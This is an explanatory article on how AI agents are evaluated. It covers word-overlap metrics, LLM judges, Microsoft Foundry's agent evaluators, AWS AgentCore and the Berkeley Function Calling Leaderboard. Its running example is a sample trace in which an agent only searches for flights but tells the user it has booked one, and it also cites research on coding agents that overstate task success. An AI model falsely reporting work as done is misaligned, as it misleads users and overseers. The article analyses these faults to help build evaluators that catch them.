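# How AI agents are evaluated on tasks, tools and user intent

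## Why a good reply is not enough to evaluate an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any program that accepts a structured request, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the system's reasoning core and tool use as how it acts.

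A chatbot without tools only produces text. An agent can also refund an order, edit a file or change a reservation, and its final message reports on that work. Evaluating an agent therefore means checking both the work and the message. Developers use evaluators, which are programs or models that score a run (one attempt by the agent at one task). Some evaluators check whether the agent completed the task. Others check whether it called the right tools with the right inputs, or whether it understood what the user wanted.

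Many common evaluators were designed for models that only produced text. *What is AI agent evaluation?*, an IBM explainer by Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer, notes that developers often still test agents this way, with measures such as coherence and relevance. It adds that an agent may update a record or send a message without producing any text, and that success then depends on whether it carried out the action correctly.

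### A short trace, step by step

A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in a run. Some sources call it a "transcript" or "trajectory". *Agent evaluators*, a documentation page for Microsoft's AI application platform, Foundry, includes a very small trace to illustrate a data format. Microsoft does not present the run as a failure, and the sample is not evidence of how a real product behaves.

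The trace opens with a system message, the developer's standing instruction to the model, which here describes it as a travel booking agent. The user then writes, "Book a flight to Paris for next Monday". The agent responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a function. The call contains the function's name, `search_flights`, and two arguments: Paris as the destination and "next Monday" as the date. The tool returns a flight number, AF123, and a time, 9:00 AM. The agent then replies, "I've booked flight AF123 to Paris departing next Monday at 9:00 AM."

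An agent learns what a tool does from the tool definition, which gives the tool's name, purpose and parameters. On the same page, Microsoft defines `search_flights` as a tool that searches for available flights to a destination on a given date. It does not make reservations, and the agent calls no other tool, so the trace contains no booking. A customer who relied on the reply would not have a ticket.

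### How evaluators score generated text

The simplest text evaluators count words. They compare the reply with a reference, a correct answer that someone wrote in advance. The F1 score, as Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators* defines it, starts from the number of words that the two texts share. Precision is that number divided by the number of words in the reply. Recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, according to Microsoft's *Built in evaluators*, the catalogue of what Foundry offers:

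F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One of Microsoft's sample pairs compares the reply "Paris is the largest city in France" with the reference "The largest city in France is Paris". Both contain the same seven words, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 1. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts matching sequences of words, so word order affects the score. Four of the reply's six two-word sequences occur in the reference. GLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are variations on the same idea. METEOR, for example, also counts synonyms as matches. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Foundry's default pass mark is 0.5.

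Word counting needs no language model, but it gives important and unimportant words the same weight. Suppose a tester's reference is the truthful reply that the flight trace supports: "I found flight AF123 to Paris departing next Monday at 9:00 AM." The agent's reply differs only in saying "I've booked" instead of "I found", so the two replies have twelve words each and share ten. Precision and recall are both 10/12, F1 is 0.83, and the agent's reply passes comfortably.

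Other text evaluators are LLM judges, which are language models that receive a rubric and some material and return a score or verdict. Foundry has judges for qualities including relevance, coherence, fluency and groundedness. Microsoft's *General purpose evaluators* and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* list the inputs each judge requires. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents first and answers from them, so the groundedness judge needs a context to compare the reply with.

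| Evaluator | What it scores | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| F1, BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Overlap of words or word sequences | Reply, reference |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning to the reference | Request, reply, reference |
| Relevance | How well the reply addresses the request | Request, reply |
| Coherence | Logical order and flow | Request, reply |
| Fluency | Grammar and readability | Reply |
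| Groundedness | Whether the context supports the reply | Reply, context; the request is optional |

In these standard forms, only groundedness takes any material from between the request and the reply, which is where an agent does its work.

### The flight reply under a text judge

Microsoft publishes the full prompt of one version of its relevance judge in *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, a source file in its .NET library. The judge receives the request and the reply in the prompt and must give a score from 1 to 5 "based solely on the given information". A 4 is for a reply that fully addresses the question with accurate and complete information. A 2 is for a reply that is factually wrong according to the information provided. The flight reply gives a flight, a city, a day and a time, and nothing in the request contradicts it, so the rubric, read literally, supports a 4.

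A language model acting as a judge can sometimes use facts from its training to make up for material missing from its inputs. In a sample output in Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the relevance judge receives only the question and the answer, yet it gives a score of 4 to the reply that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and describes it as correct. But a judge could not use its training to check whether an airline's database holds a particular reservation.

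The fluency judge receives even less information, only the reply. The rubric in *FluencyEvaluator.cs*, a companion file, puts plain, correct sentences at level 3 and requires more complex ones for level 4. The flight reply fits about level 3, which is Foundry's default pass mark. Microsoft warns that scores may be unreliable for replies under about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and this reply is close to that limit. Microsoft also states that its fluency and coherence evaluators measure writing quality "independent of factual correctness", so a pass would be consistent with their design.

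Groundedness is the exception. If the judge receives the search result as context, it will find support for the flight number and the time but not for the booking, so it should mark the reply down. Microsoft's evaluator can take its context from tool results when the agent's response includes tool calls. Even so, it measures whether the sources support the reply, not whether the agent completed the task. If the agent had truthfully replied that it had found flight AF123, the reply would have been fully grounded, but the user would still have had no booking.

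Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on seeing the source material. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replies that the retrieved passages do not allow an answer. A judge that received only this reply flagged no error in three runs. When it also received the passages, it identified the one that gives a price range. On one of the seven benchmarks, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source beat the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The tests used text, not agents' tool calls. Most of the paper's numerical predictions derived from theory failed, but these accuracy scores were measured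 directly.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a similar test on agents. He built a simulated customer-support desk and a scripted agent that always follows the rules, then inserted single faults into its runs. This produced 400 traces, 100 clean and 300 faulty. In 200 of the faulty traces, the final reply was identical to the clean run's. In one such fault, the agent refunds the correct amount without checking eligibility.

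A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two rates paired discrimination. Here it is zero, and he points out that it must be, because the judge's input is the same in both cases. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

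The same model, given the whole trace and told to check each step, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It did much worse when the fault was an invented promise in the reply. It caught one of the four promises tested every time, but the other three in only 1 of 42 faults. So a judge needs the trace, but having it does not ensure that the judge compares the reply with it, as the flight sample requires. The faults and the agent were artificial, and the judge was a fairly small model (14 billion parameters), so these rates may not carry over to other settings.

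Agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims in its collection, or 69.3%, as overstating the success of the task. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents misreport, because it covers only unfaithful claims. In one case an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a branch of the code repository and reported "Done". Each of these steps had succeeded, but the delivery was incomplete because the pull request the agent was supposed to update, a proposal to add code to the project, tracked a different branch.

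### What changes when the system acts

The most important difference is that an agent changes things outside the conversation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the example of booking a flight. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which an evaluator can check directly. Such an end-state check compares the environment after the run with the state it should be in, regardless of how the agent describes its work.

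An agent also takes several steps, and an early mistake can affect later ones. In the flight trace, the agent passes "next Monday" to a tool whose definition specifies a date as YYYY-MM-DD. The tool would reject the call if it enforced that format, but otherwise it might interpret the phrase as the wrong Monday. Later steps would then use the wrong date, even if they were otherwise correct. The reply would look the same for either Monday, so an evaluator has to inspect the arguments passed to the tool to find the error.

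Checking an agent's steps is difficult because a task can often be done well in more than one way. An agent might look up the customer's details before or after searching for flights. Anthropic found that tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls are too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model failed one flight-booking task in a benchmark after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that, in Anthropic's view, gave the user a better result.

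The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A customer-service agent has to work every time, so its chance of repeated success matters more than its success rate on a single run.

An evaluation also has to consider user intent, which is what the user wants done, including what the request leaves unsaid. "Book a flight to Paris for next Monday" gives no departure city, budget or preferred time of day, and the `search_flights` definition has no parameter for the departure city. A human travel agent would ask for the missing details. When an AI agent asks, the user reveals their intent over several turns, and an evaluator that reads only the first request and the last reply misses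 most of it. A fixed list of questions cannot test this well either, because what the user says next depends on what the agent asked. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often need a second language model, known as a simulated user, to play the user.

### Outcome and process

Outcome evaluation, which Microsoft calls system evaluation, scores what a run achieved, while process evaluation scores the steps the agent took. For the flight trace, outcome evaluation would check whether the user now has a seat on a suitable flight. Process evaluation would check whether `search_flights` was the right tool, whether its arguments were valid and whether the agent used the result correctly.

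An evaluation has to check both the agent's steps and the end state. Even if the search in the flight trace had been flawless, the user would still have no ticket. In Mohammadi's support desk, 175 of the 300 faulty runs ended in the correct refund or the correct handover to a human. An end-state check would have passed all 175, including refunds where the agent skipped the eligibility check.

Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. That works when the steps are only a means to the result, but some steps are obligations in themselves. For example, a business needs a customer's identity verified before money moves, even when the refund turns out to be due. Benchmarks have moved toward checking such obligations. According to Hu and colleagues, they first measured whether individual function calls were correct, then whether whole tasks succeeded,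 and more recently added compliance with safety rules and operating guidelines.

### Code, language models and people

Evaluators also differ in who or what does the scoring. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable. For the flight trace, a few lines could query the reservations table or test whether the date argument has the form YYYY-MM-DD, which "next Monday" would fail. But code rejects valid answers its author did not anticipate. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. The score rose to 95% after the company fixed this and other faults in the benchmark and gave the agent a less restrictive setup.

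An LLM judge handles varied wording and tasks with no single right answer better than code does, but it costs more and can return different verdicts on the same run. Its flags can also fail to separate faulty runs from clean ones. When Mohammadi gave the whole trace to a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, it flagged 99% of the faulty runs and every clean one. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, an option that Microsoft's relevance rubric does not offer. Microsoft's *Evaluate models, prompts, and agents*, a guide for programmers, cautions that a model-generated score does not prove that an answer is correct.

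Developers still use human experts as the standard for calibrating LLM judges. Experts are slow and expensive, so teams usually have them read only a sample of traces. Researchers also use human verdicts to test evaluators. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), for example, provides complete traces in which people have labelled how effective each step was, and measures how well language models can reproduce those labels.

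## Microsoft Foundry: nine evaluators applied to one trace

Microsoft Foundry has nine built-in evaluators for agents. Each one takes messages from a run and returns a pass or a fail. Two of them get that result by converting a score from 1 to 5. The flight trace and its tool definition are enough to work out what almost all of the nine should return.

### From three metrics to nine

*Unlocking the Power of Agentic Applications* (Liu, 2025) announced three metrics for agents in April 2025, when the platform was still called Azure AI Foundry. Intent resolution measured how well an agent identifies a request, including how well it asks clarifying questions and reminds users of what it can do. Tool call accuracy covered choosing the right tools, passing them correct parameters and calling them in the best order. Task adherence measured whether the response kept to the agent's assigned task,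 given its system message and earlier steps. The announcement also included response completeness, which compares a reply with a reference. Microsoft's *Evaluation*, a guide to its Agent Framework library, groups response completeness with text measures such as coherence and fluency.

Microsoft later changed two of the three scales. According to Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview)*, tool call accuracy began as a pass rate. A judge marked each call as accurate or not and the evaluator reported the average, so an agent with three accurate calls out of four scored 0.75. In Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, the evaluator gives a single score from 1 to 5 that accounts for missing and excessive calls. Task adherence went from a 1-to-5 score to pass or fail. The names stayed the same, so a team comparing old results with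 new ones could mistake a change of scale for a change in its agent.

The six later evaluators are task completion, task navigation efficiency and four that each examine one part of tool use: tool selection, tool input accuracy, tool output utilization and tool call success. An earlier copy of Microsoft's catalogue marks navigation efficiency and all five tool evaluators as previews. The current page marks only task completion, task adherence and intent resolution as previews. Microsoft offers previews without a service-level agreement and advises against using them in production.

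In June, Kohlmeier (2026) wrote in *Build 2026* that evaluations in Foundry had become generally available that spring. However, the evaluators that check whether an agent completed the task, followed instructions and understood the user are still in preview. Kohlmeier also announced previews of multi-turn evaluation, which scores whole conversations, and of user simulation, which generates test conversations. A third new preview, the rubric evaluator, derives weighted criteria from a particular agent's intended behaviour. In a sample rubric from Microsoft, recognising the user's intent has a weight of 9 and general quality a weight of 5.

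### What each evaluator needs and returns

Foundry's two main inputs are the query and the response. The query is the conversation up to the user's request, including the system message if the developer supplies it. The response is everything that follows: the agent's tool calls, their results and its final reply.

| Evaluator | Question | Required inputs | Result | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
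| Task completion (preview) | Did the agent fully complete the task? | Query, response | Pass or fail | No |
| Task adherence (preview) | Did it follow the rules and constraints in its instructions? | Query, response | Pass or fail | No |
| Task navigation efficiency | Did it take the expected steps efficiently? | Agent's actions, expected actions | Pass or fail, with precision, recall and F1 | Yes |
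| Intent resolution (preview) | Did it identify and address what the user wanted? | Query, response | 1–5, pass at 3 | No |
| Tool call accuracy | Did it make the right calls, with correct parameters and no redundancy? | Query, tool definitions, and either the response or the tool calls | 1–5, pass at 3 | No |
| Tool selection | Did it choose the correct and necessary tools? | Query, tool definitions, and either the response or the tool calls | Pass or fail | No |
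| Tool input accuracy | Did it give the tools correct parameters? | Query, response, tool definitions | Pass or fail | No |
| Tool output utilization | Did it use the results correctly in its reasoning and reply? | Query, response, tool definitions | Pass or fail | No |
| Tool call success | Did the calls run without technical errors? | Response | Pass or fail | No |

Developers can change the default pass mark of 3. Eight of the nine evaluators are LLM judges. The ninth, task navigation efficiency, needs no model because it compares the agent's steps with a list of expected steps. It is the only evaluator that requires such a reference, so developers can run the other eight on live conversations, where no correct answer has been written in advance. The judges must then infer what a correct run would look like from the request, the instructions and the tool definitions.

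Microsoft classes the first four evaluators in the table as system evaluation and the five tool evaluators as process evaluation. Navigation efficiency is an odd fit for system evaluation because it scores the steps the agent took rather than what it achieved.

### The published rubrics

Microsoft has published the full prompts for the three original evaluators in its .NET library, which marks them as experimental (Microsoft, 2025). Foundry may now use different wording, since tool call accuracy, for instance, still has a yes-or-no scale in the library. But the files show exactly what such a judge receives and how Microsoft words its instructions.

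The prompt in *IntentResolutionEvaluator.cs* divides intent resolution into understanding, which is how accurately the agent grasped the user's need, and resolution, which is how fully its response met that need. The judge has to write down the intent the agent perceived and the user's actual intent. The judge then records whether the agent detected the right intent and whether it resolved that intent, and gives a single score. A response scores 3 if it "partially addresses the user intent but lacks complete details" and 5 if it "directly addresses the user intent and fully resolves it".

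In all the examples in this prompt, a user asks how to bake a chocolate cake, and none involves a tool. The reply that earns a 3 tells the user to preheat the oven and mix the ingredients before baking. Microsoft's model answer marks the intent there as correctly detected but not resolved, and does the same at level 4, where the recipe lacks measurements. Since 3 is a pass, a run can pass intent resolution even when the judge has recorded that the agent did not resolve the intent.

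*TaskAdherenceEvaluator.cs* also has five levels. Level 2 is for a response that "partially aligns with instructions but has critical gaps", and level 3 is for one that "meets the core requirements but lacks precision or clarity". The examples are five answers to a request for a weekend itinerary in Paris, ranging from a remark about the city's rich history to a plan for each part of both days. As in the cake examples, the better answer is always the fuller one. Neither prompt includes an example of an agent falsely claiming to have done something.

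The prompt in *ToolCallAccuracyEvaluator.cs* does deal with actions. It tells the judge to consider five factors:

- whether the call is relevant to the conversation
- whether its parameters match the tool definition and suit the request
- whether the parameter values come from the conversation
- whether the result is likely to be useful
- whether the call makes sense at that point

A tool call counts as accurate only if it is "directly relevant and very likely to help resolve the user's need". The judge receives the earlier conversation, the tool calls with their results, and the tool definitions. It does not receive the agent's final reply, so it cannot detect a false claim in that reply.

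### The flight trace, scored nine ways

The verdicts below come from applying Microsoft's published criteria to the trace, not from running Foundry. A judge model could decide the closer cases differently.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Fail | The user asked for a booking and has none |
| Task adherence | Fail, arguable | The agent did not do its assigned task, but it broke no explicit rule |
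| Task navigation efficiency | No verdict | Microsoft supplies no expected steps for this trace |
| Intent resolution | Pass | The agent understood that the user wanted a flight to Paris next Monday |
| Tool call accuracy | Fail, arguable | The only call is relevant but has a badly formatted date |
| Tool selection | Pass | The agent chose the only tool it had, and a search was a sensible first step |
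| Tool input accuracy | Fail | "next Monday" is not in the form YYYY-MM-DD |
| Tool output utilization | Fail | The reply presents a search result as a booking |
| Tool call success | Pass | The tool returned a flight and no error |

Tool input accuracy is the strictest test of the date. Microsoft lists six criteria and requires the parameters to satisfy all of them.

| Criterion | The `search_flights` call | Met? |
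|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Both values come from the user's request | Yes |
| Type compliance | Both values are strings, as the definition requires | Yes |
| Format compliance | The date should have the form YYYY-MM-DD | No |
| Required parameters | The call includes a destination and a date | Yes |
| No unexpected parameters | The call includes nothing else | Yes |
| Value appropriateness | Both values reflect the request, but "next Monday" means nothing without today's date | Arguable |

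One failure is enough for a failing result, and the agent could not easily have avoided this one because the trace doesn't include the current date. Sending 2026-12-07 would have satisfied the format, but the judge could not have confirmed from the conversation that this was the Monday the user meant. A developer could fix this by putting the current date in the system message.

Tool call accuracy could pass or fail the agent for the same error. A fail is the more natural reading, because the evaluator checks whether the parameters are correct and the agent's only call has an incorrect one. But Microsoft lists the factors behind the 1-to-5 score without defining each level, so a lenient judge could treat the date error as minor and give the call a 3. The yes-or-no rubric in the .NET library would probably pass the call, because a search is relevant, the words "next Monday" appear in the conversation,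 and the tool definition includes a date parameter.

Other verdicts depend on the missing booking. Task completion requires a usable deliverable that meets all the user's requirements, and a flight number without a reservation does not qualify. The task completion judge does not require the tool definitions, so it may have to infer from the name `search_flights` that the tool only searches. The judge for tool output utilization receives the definitions and can compare the tool's description with the result and the reply, so it is the evaluator most likely to catch the false claim.

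Task adherence is less clear-cut. The system message only describes the model as a travel booking agent, so there is no procedure for the agent to violate. But booking was its assigned task, and "critical gaps" is a fair description of its failure to book anything. *Evaluating AI Agents* (aprilk, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's Foundry blog, supports this reading. In its example, a low task adherence score leads a developer to a trace where the agent looked up an order twice but never issued the refund.

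The trace would pass intent resolution at most of the scores a judge might plausibly give. A judge that accepted the reply as true would give it a 4 or a 5. One that detected the missing booking could still give a 3, because the agent understood the request but did not resolve it. Microsoft's sample output for this evaluator, which illustrates the data format, happens to involve a flight to Paris. It gives a score of 4 and the reason that the agent correctly identified the user's intent to book. The agent would do worse under Liu's original definition because it never asked where the user was flying from, but the published prompt does not mention clarifying questions.

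The pass for tool selection depends on which tools the agent had. If the definitions had also included a `book_flight` tool, the same run should fail, because the agent would have left out a tool it needed. The pass for tool call success is even weaker. The tool evidently accepted "next Monday", but its result contains no date, so the trace doesn't show which Monday it searched.

Task navigation efficiency cannot score the run until someone lists the expected steps. Suppose a tester expects a search followed by a booking. The agent's only step, `search_flights`, is on that list, so its precision is 1, but it took one of the two expected steps, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The run fails whether the evaluator requires an exact match, the expected steps in order, or the expected steps in any order. If the tester instead derives the list from the tools available, it contains only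 `search_flights`, and the run passes with perfect scores.

### What separate scores reveal

By this reading, the run passes three of the eight evaluators that can score it. Reporting only that fraction, or an overall fail, would hide the run's several distinct faults. The next table changes one thing at a time. In the last column, the agent has a booking tool, uses it, receives a confirmation for the right Monday and reports it, but the search still contains "next Monday".

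| Evaluator | Original run | Correct date | Truthful reply | Real booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Tool input accuracy | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Tool output utilization | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

If a developer corrected the date, tool input accuracy would change to a pass, confirming that the fix worked even though the user still has no ticket. If task completion were the only score, the first two repairs would appear to have achieved nothing. After the third, that score would not reveal the badly formatted date.

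The combination of verdicts also helps locate the cause. In the original run, task completion fails but tool selection passes, which suggests that the agent lacked a suitable tool rather than choosing badly from the tools it had. Rewriting the prompt to encourage better tool choices would not help. The developer needs to add a booking tool or tell the agent to explain that it can only search.

Some of the nine scores overlap, however, so they are not independent evidence. Tool call accuracy measures much the same thing as tool selection and tool input accuracy together, so the date error can cause two failures. The false claim about the booking would do the customer more harm, but it directly causes only one failure, under tool output utilization. An average of the scores would therefore give more weight to the date error, the less harmful fault.

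Intent resolution overlaps with task completion, since both measure whether the agent met the user's need. The flight trace fails both task completion and task adherence, but an agent can pass one and fail the other. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that refunded the correct amount without checking eligibility would complete the task but break its instructions. An agent that followed every rule but found no available flights would adhere to its task without completing it.

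Microsoft's suggested starting sets omit task completion and tool output utilization, two of the most useful evaluators for this trace. By default, Microsoft's Agent Framework runs relevance, coherence and task adherence in Foundry, and adds tool call accuracy when it has tool definitions. For tool-calling agents, aprilk suggests task adherence, tool call accuracy and intent resolution. Relevance, coherence and intent resolution would probably pass the flight run, and tool call accuracy depends mainly on the date. Detecting the missing booking would therefore depend on task adherence, whose verdict is arguable.

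Code can cover part of this gap without a judge. Agent Framework includes checks for whether an agent called a named tool and whether the arguments match expected ones. A check for a call to `book_flight` would fail the flight trace, but only if the developer knew in advance that the task required that tool.

### Limits of the nine evaluators

All nine evaluators work from the record of the conversation, and none queries the system that the agent was supposed to change. If a booking tool returned a confirmation but the airline's database failed to save the reservation, every evaluator could still pass the run. What Microsoft calls system evaluation therefore does not check the end state. aprilk recommends that test cases for tool-calling agents specify a verifiable state of the system, such as an issued refund, and that developers write custom evaluators to check it.

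The verdicts also depend on how much of the run the developer supplies. On the same page as the flight trace, Microsoft gives a shorter sample in which the query is only the user's request and the response is only the claim to have booked. Foundry accepts this format, but it contains no tool calls, so a task completion judge would have no evidence against the claim and could reasonably pass the response.

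In a longer conversation, the developer has to choose where the query ends and the response begins. Microsoft's Agent Framework splits the conversation at the last user message by default. If the user had replied "Thanks" to the false confirmation, only what the agent wrote next would count as the response, and the flight search would be part of the query. For task completion, Microsoft recommends treating everything after the first user message as the response.

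The evaluator in *ToolCallAccuracyEvaluator.cs* returns an error message instead of a score when the response contains no tool calls, and Microsoft's early documentation also required at least one call. An agent that invented a booking without searching would therefore receive no tool call accuracy score, whereas a low score would have alerted the developer.

Some of Foundry's own tools cause further gaps. Microsoft lists seven with limited support:

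- Web Search
- Code Interpreter
- Azure AI Search
- Bing Grounding
- Bing Custom Search
- SharePoint Grounding
- Fabric Data Agent

If a conversation includes calls to any of these, Microsoft advises developers not to use the evaluators for tool call accuracy, tool input accuracy, tool output utilization, tool call success and groundedness. For a travel agent that found its flight through Web Search, this would rule out four of the five tool evaluators, including the one most likely to catch the false claim. The evaluators do support File Search, developer-defined functions, and tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking models to outside services.

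In the classic version, the tool call accuracy evaluator passes any run that uses an unsupported tool, with a note that it could not evaluate the tool. Microsoft considers this an easy way to filter out such runs, but a team that reports pass rates without filtering will count them as successes. Microsoft suggests wrapping an unsupported tool in a user-defined function so that the evaluator can assess it.

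Results also depend on the judge model. Microsoft tuned the three .NET prompts for GPT-4o and warns that results can be especially poor with smaller models. It now recommends gpt-5-mini for complex evaluations in Foundry. Microsoft has also tested how closely a judge agrees with people on intent resolution. When scores change, aprilk advises developers to read the judge's reasoning and the trace, because the evaluator sometimes misjudges a valid response.

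### Amazon's three levels

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar service in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), the service had 13 built-in evaluators in March, covering response quality, safety, task completion and tool use. AWS's *Evaluators* explains that these are LLM judges that customers cannot reconfigure, although AWS will keep improving them. Customers can also write their own evaluators, as prompts or as code.

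Microsoft separates outcomes from steps, while AWS sorts its evaluators by how much of the interaction they score. Session-level evaluators score the entire conversation, for example on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Trace-level evaluators score one response on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, so AWS uses "trace" to mean a single turn rather than the record of a whole run. Tool-call-level evaluators score the choice of tool and its parameters.

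The flight run consists of one session, one turn and one tool call. Under the same reading of Microsoft's criteria, it should fail on the user's goal at the session level. At the tool call level, it should pass on tool selection and fail on parameters.

Evaluators with similar names can work at different levels. AWS also hosts a task completion evaluator from another supplier, DeepEval, which runs on a single turn. If the user gives the destination in one message and the date in another, the agent could handle one turn correctly without having completed the task yet.

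The level does not always determine how much the judge reads, either. AWS's *Skill evaluators* describes two evaluators for agents that load skills, which are files of reusable instructions. One judges whether the agent loaded a suitable skill and answers yes or no. The other scores how fully the agent followed the skill's steps, from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.25. Both attach a result to the tool call that loaded the skill, but the second reads the whole session because the agent may carry out the steps at any later point. The second evaluator resembles Microsoft's task adherence but gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail.

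AWS also lets developers supply references: correct answers for individual responses, statements that should hold for a session, and expected sequences of tool calls. For the flight agent, one statement could be that it obtained a booking confirmation before telling the user the flight was booked. According to Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, the evaluators that compare tool sequences run only in batch or on-demand evaluations and cannot monitor live traffic.

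## The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard: checking tool calls by code

Most of Foundry's agent evaluators ask a language model whether a tool call was right. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, instead uses code to compare the model's call with a reference. "Function call" is another name for a tool call. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe their benchmark as the de facto standard for evaluating such calls.

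The benchmark has had four versions, according to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the download page for its software. The first tested single requests. The second added "live" requests and tools, which companies and open-source users contributed. The third added conversations with several turns, and the fourth added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

### The syntax-tree check

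A single-turn item contains a request, one or more tool definitions and a reference. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces an item in which a user asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that shows a six 60% of the time. The tool definition requires two whole numbers and a decimal, and the reference is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

This item is marked in BFCL's data to be checked by running the function and comparing the result. That is impractical for thousands of tools, many of which belong to outside companies, so BFCL's main single-turn check analyzes the call without running it. The program converts the call into an abstract syntax tree, which stores the function name and each argument separately. As *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains, the tree omits details such as spacing, so they don't affect the comparison.

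The check then works as follows:

1. The program extracts the call from the model's output. Models write calls in different formats, so BFCL has a separate decoder for each one. Output that the decoder cannot read fails.
2. It counts the calls, which must equal the number in the reference.
3. It compares the function name with the reference. An invented name fails, and so does the wrong choice from the available tools.
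4. It checks that the call includes every required parameter and no unexpected ones.
5. It checks types. A parameter defined as a whole number must receive a number, not text.
6. It compares each value with a list of accepted values.

The item passes only if the call meets every condition. *Live API-Bench* (2025) uses BFCL's error-analysis script and labels each failed answer only by its first error, in roughly this order. A call with the wrong function name and a wrong value therefore counts only as a naming error, so the totals understate errors that come later in the list.

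*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) describes an item that shows how the last step can go wrong. The user asks for the humidity in Miami, Florida, over the next seven days. The right tool is `weather.humidity_forecast`, and the accepted values for its `location` parameter are "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". For the table, we assume that the tool also requires a whole number called `days`.

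| Arguments | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `location="Miami, Florida", days=7` | Pass | Both values are on their lists |
| `location="Miami, Florida", days="7"` | Fail | The quotation marks make the number text |
| `location="Miami, Florida"` | Fail | A required parameter is missing |
| `location="Miami, FL", days=7` | Fail | The place is right, but the list omits this spelling |
| `location="FL", days=7` | Pass | The list includes the state, although the user asked about a city |

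The fourth verdict is a false fail, in which an evaluator rejects a good answer, and the fifth is a false pass, in which it accepts a bad one. A forecast for all of Florida would be little use to someone in Miami.

### How often the accepted lists are wrong

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had a language model rephrase 200 BFCL requests without changing their meaning, and tested nine models on both versions. Scores fell from 90.5–97.5% on the original requests to 76.5–85% on the rephrased ones. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were values that didn't match the expected answer, such as "Miami, FL" when the rephrased request used the abbreviation. They conclude that the evaluation method, more than the models, caused most of these failures.

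The problem is smaller on BFCL's original wording, which its lists of accepted answers were written to fit. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a corrected checker and ran both versions on GPT-5.3-chat's answers to 2,351 single-turn items. The model scored 84.13% with BFCL's checker and 86.73% with the corrected one. The corrected checker accepted 67 answers that BFCL had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL had accepted. BFCL rejected about 373 answers, so by this count roughly 18% of its failures were false fails.

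Agarwal and colleagues identify five causes:

- BFCL compares lists item by item, so it rejects a correct set of values in a different order.
- It rejects a call that omits a parameter in the reference, even when the tool's default value is the correct one.
- It treats some differences in capital letters, spacing, punctuation or date format as errors.
- It cannot properly check arguments that contain other structured data.
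- It can confuse a list of acceptable alternatives with a value that is itself a list.

The corrected checker could accept a value that is close but wrong, because it counts phrases of several words as correct when a small language model scores them as similar enough to the reference.

BFCL's checker works much worse on other benchmarks' data. On the ConFETTI benchmark, it rejected all 506 of GPT-5.3-chat's answers, while the corrected version accepted 269. A team using the checker on its own tools therefore has to write reference answers in the format the checker requires, and test them.

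A call can also match the reference and still be useless to the user. Suppose the flight trace were a BFCL item whose reference was a search for flights to Paris on the right date. An agent that sent that search would pass even if it then claimed to have booked a ticket, because the check covers only the call. If the person who wrote the item had instead decided that a search tool cannot fulfil a request to book, the same call would fail.

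### Several calls, or none

Some requests, such as one for the weather in two cities, need more than one call. BFCL labels these items "parallel". The number of calls must match exactly, according to *UniACE* (2026), which restates BFCL's rules as instructions for an LLM judge. The calls can come in any order, but one wrong call fails the whole item. If a model gets each call right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass about 86% of items that need three calls.

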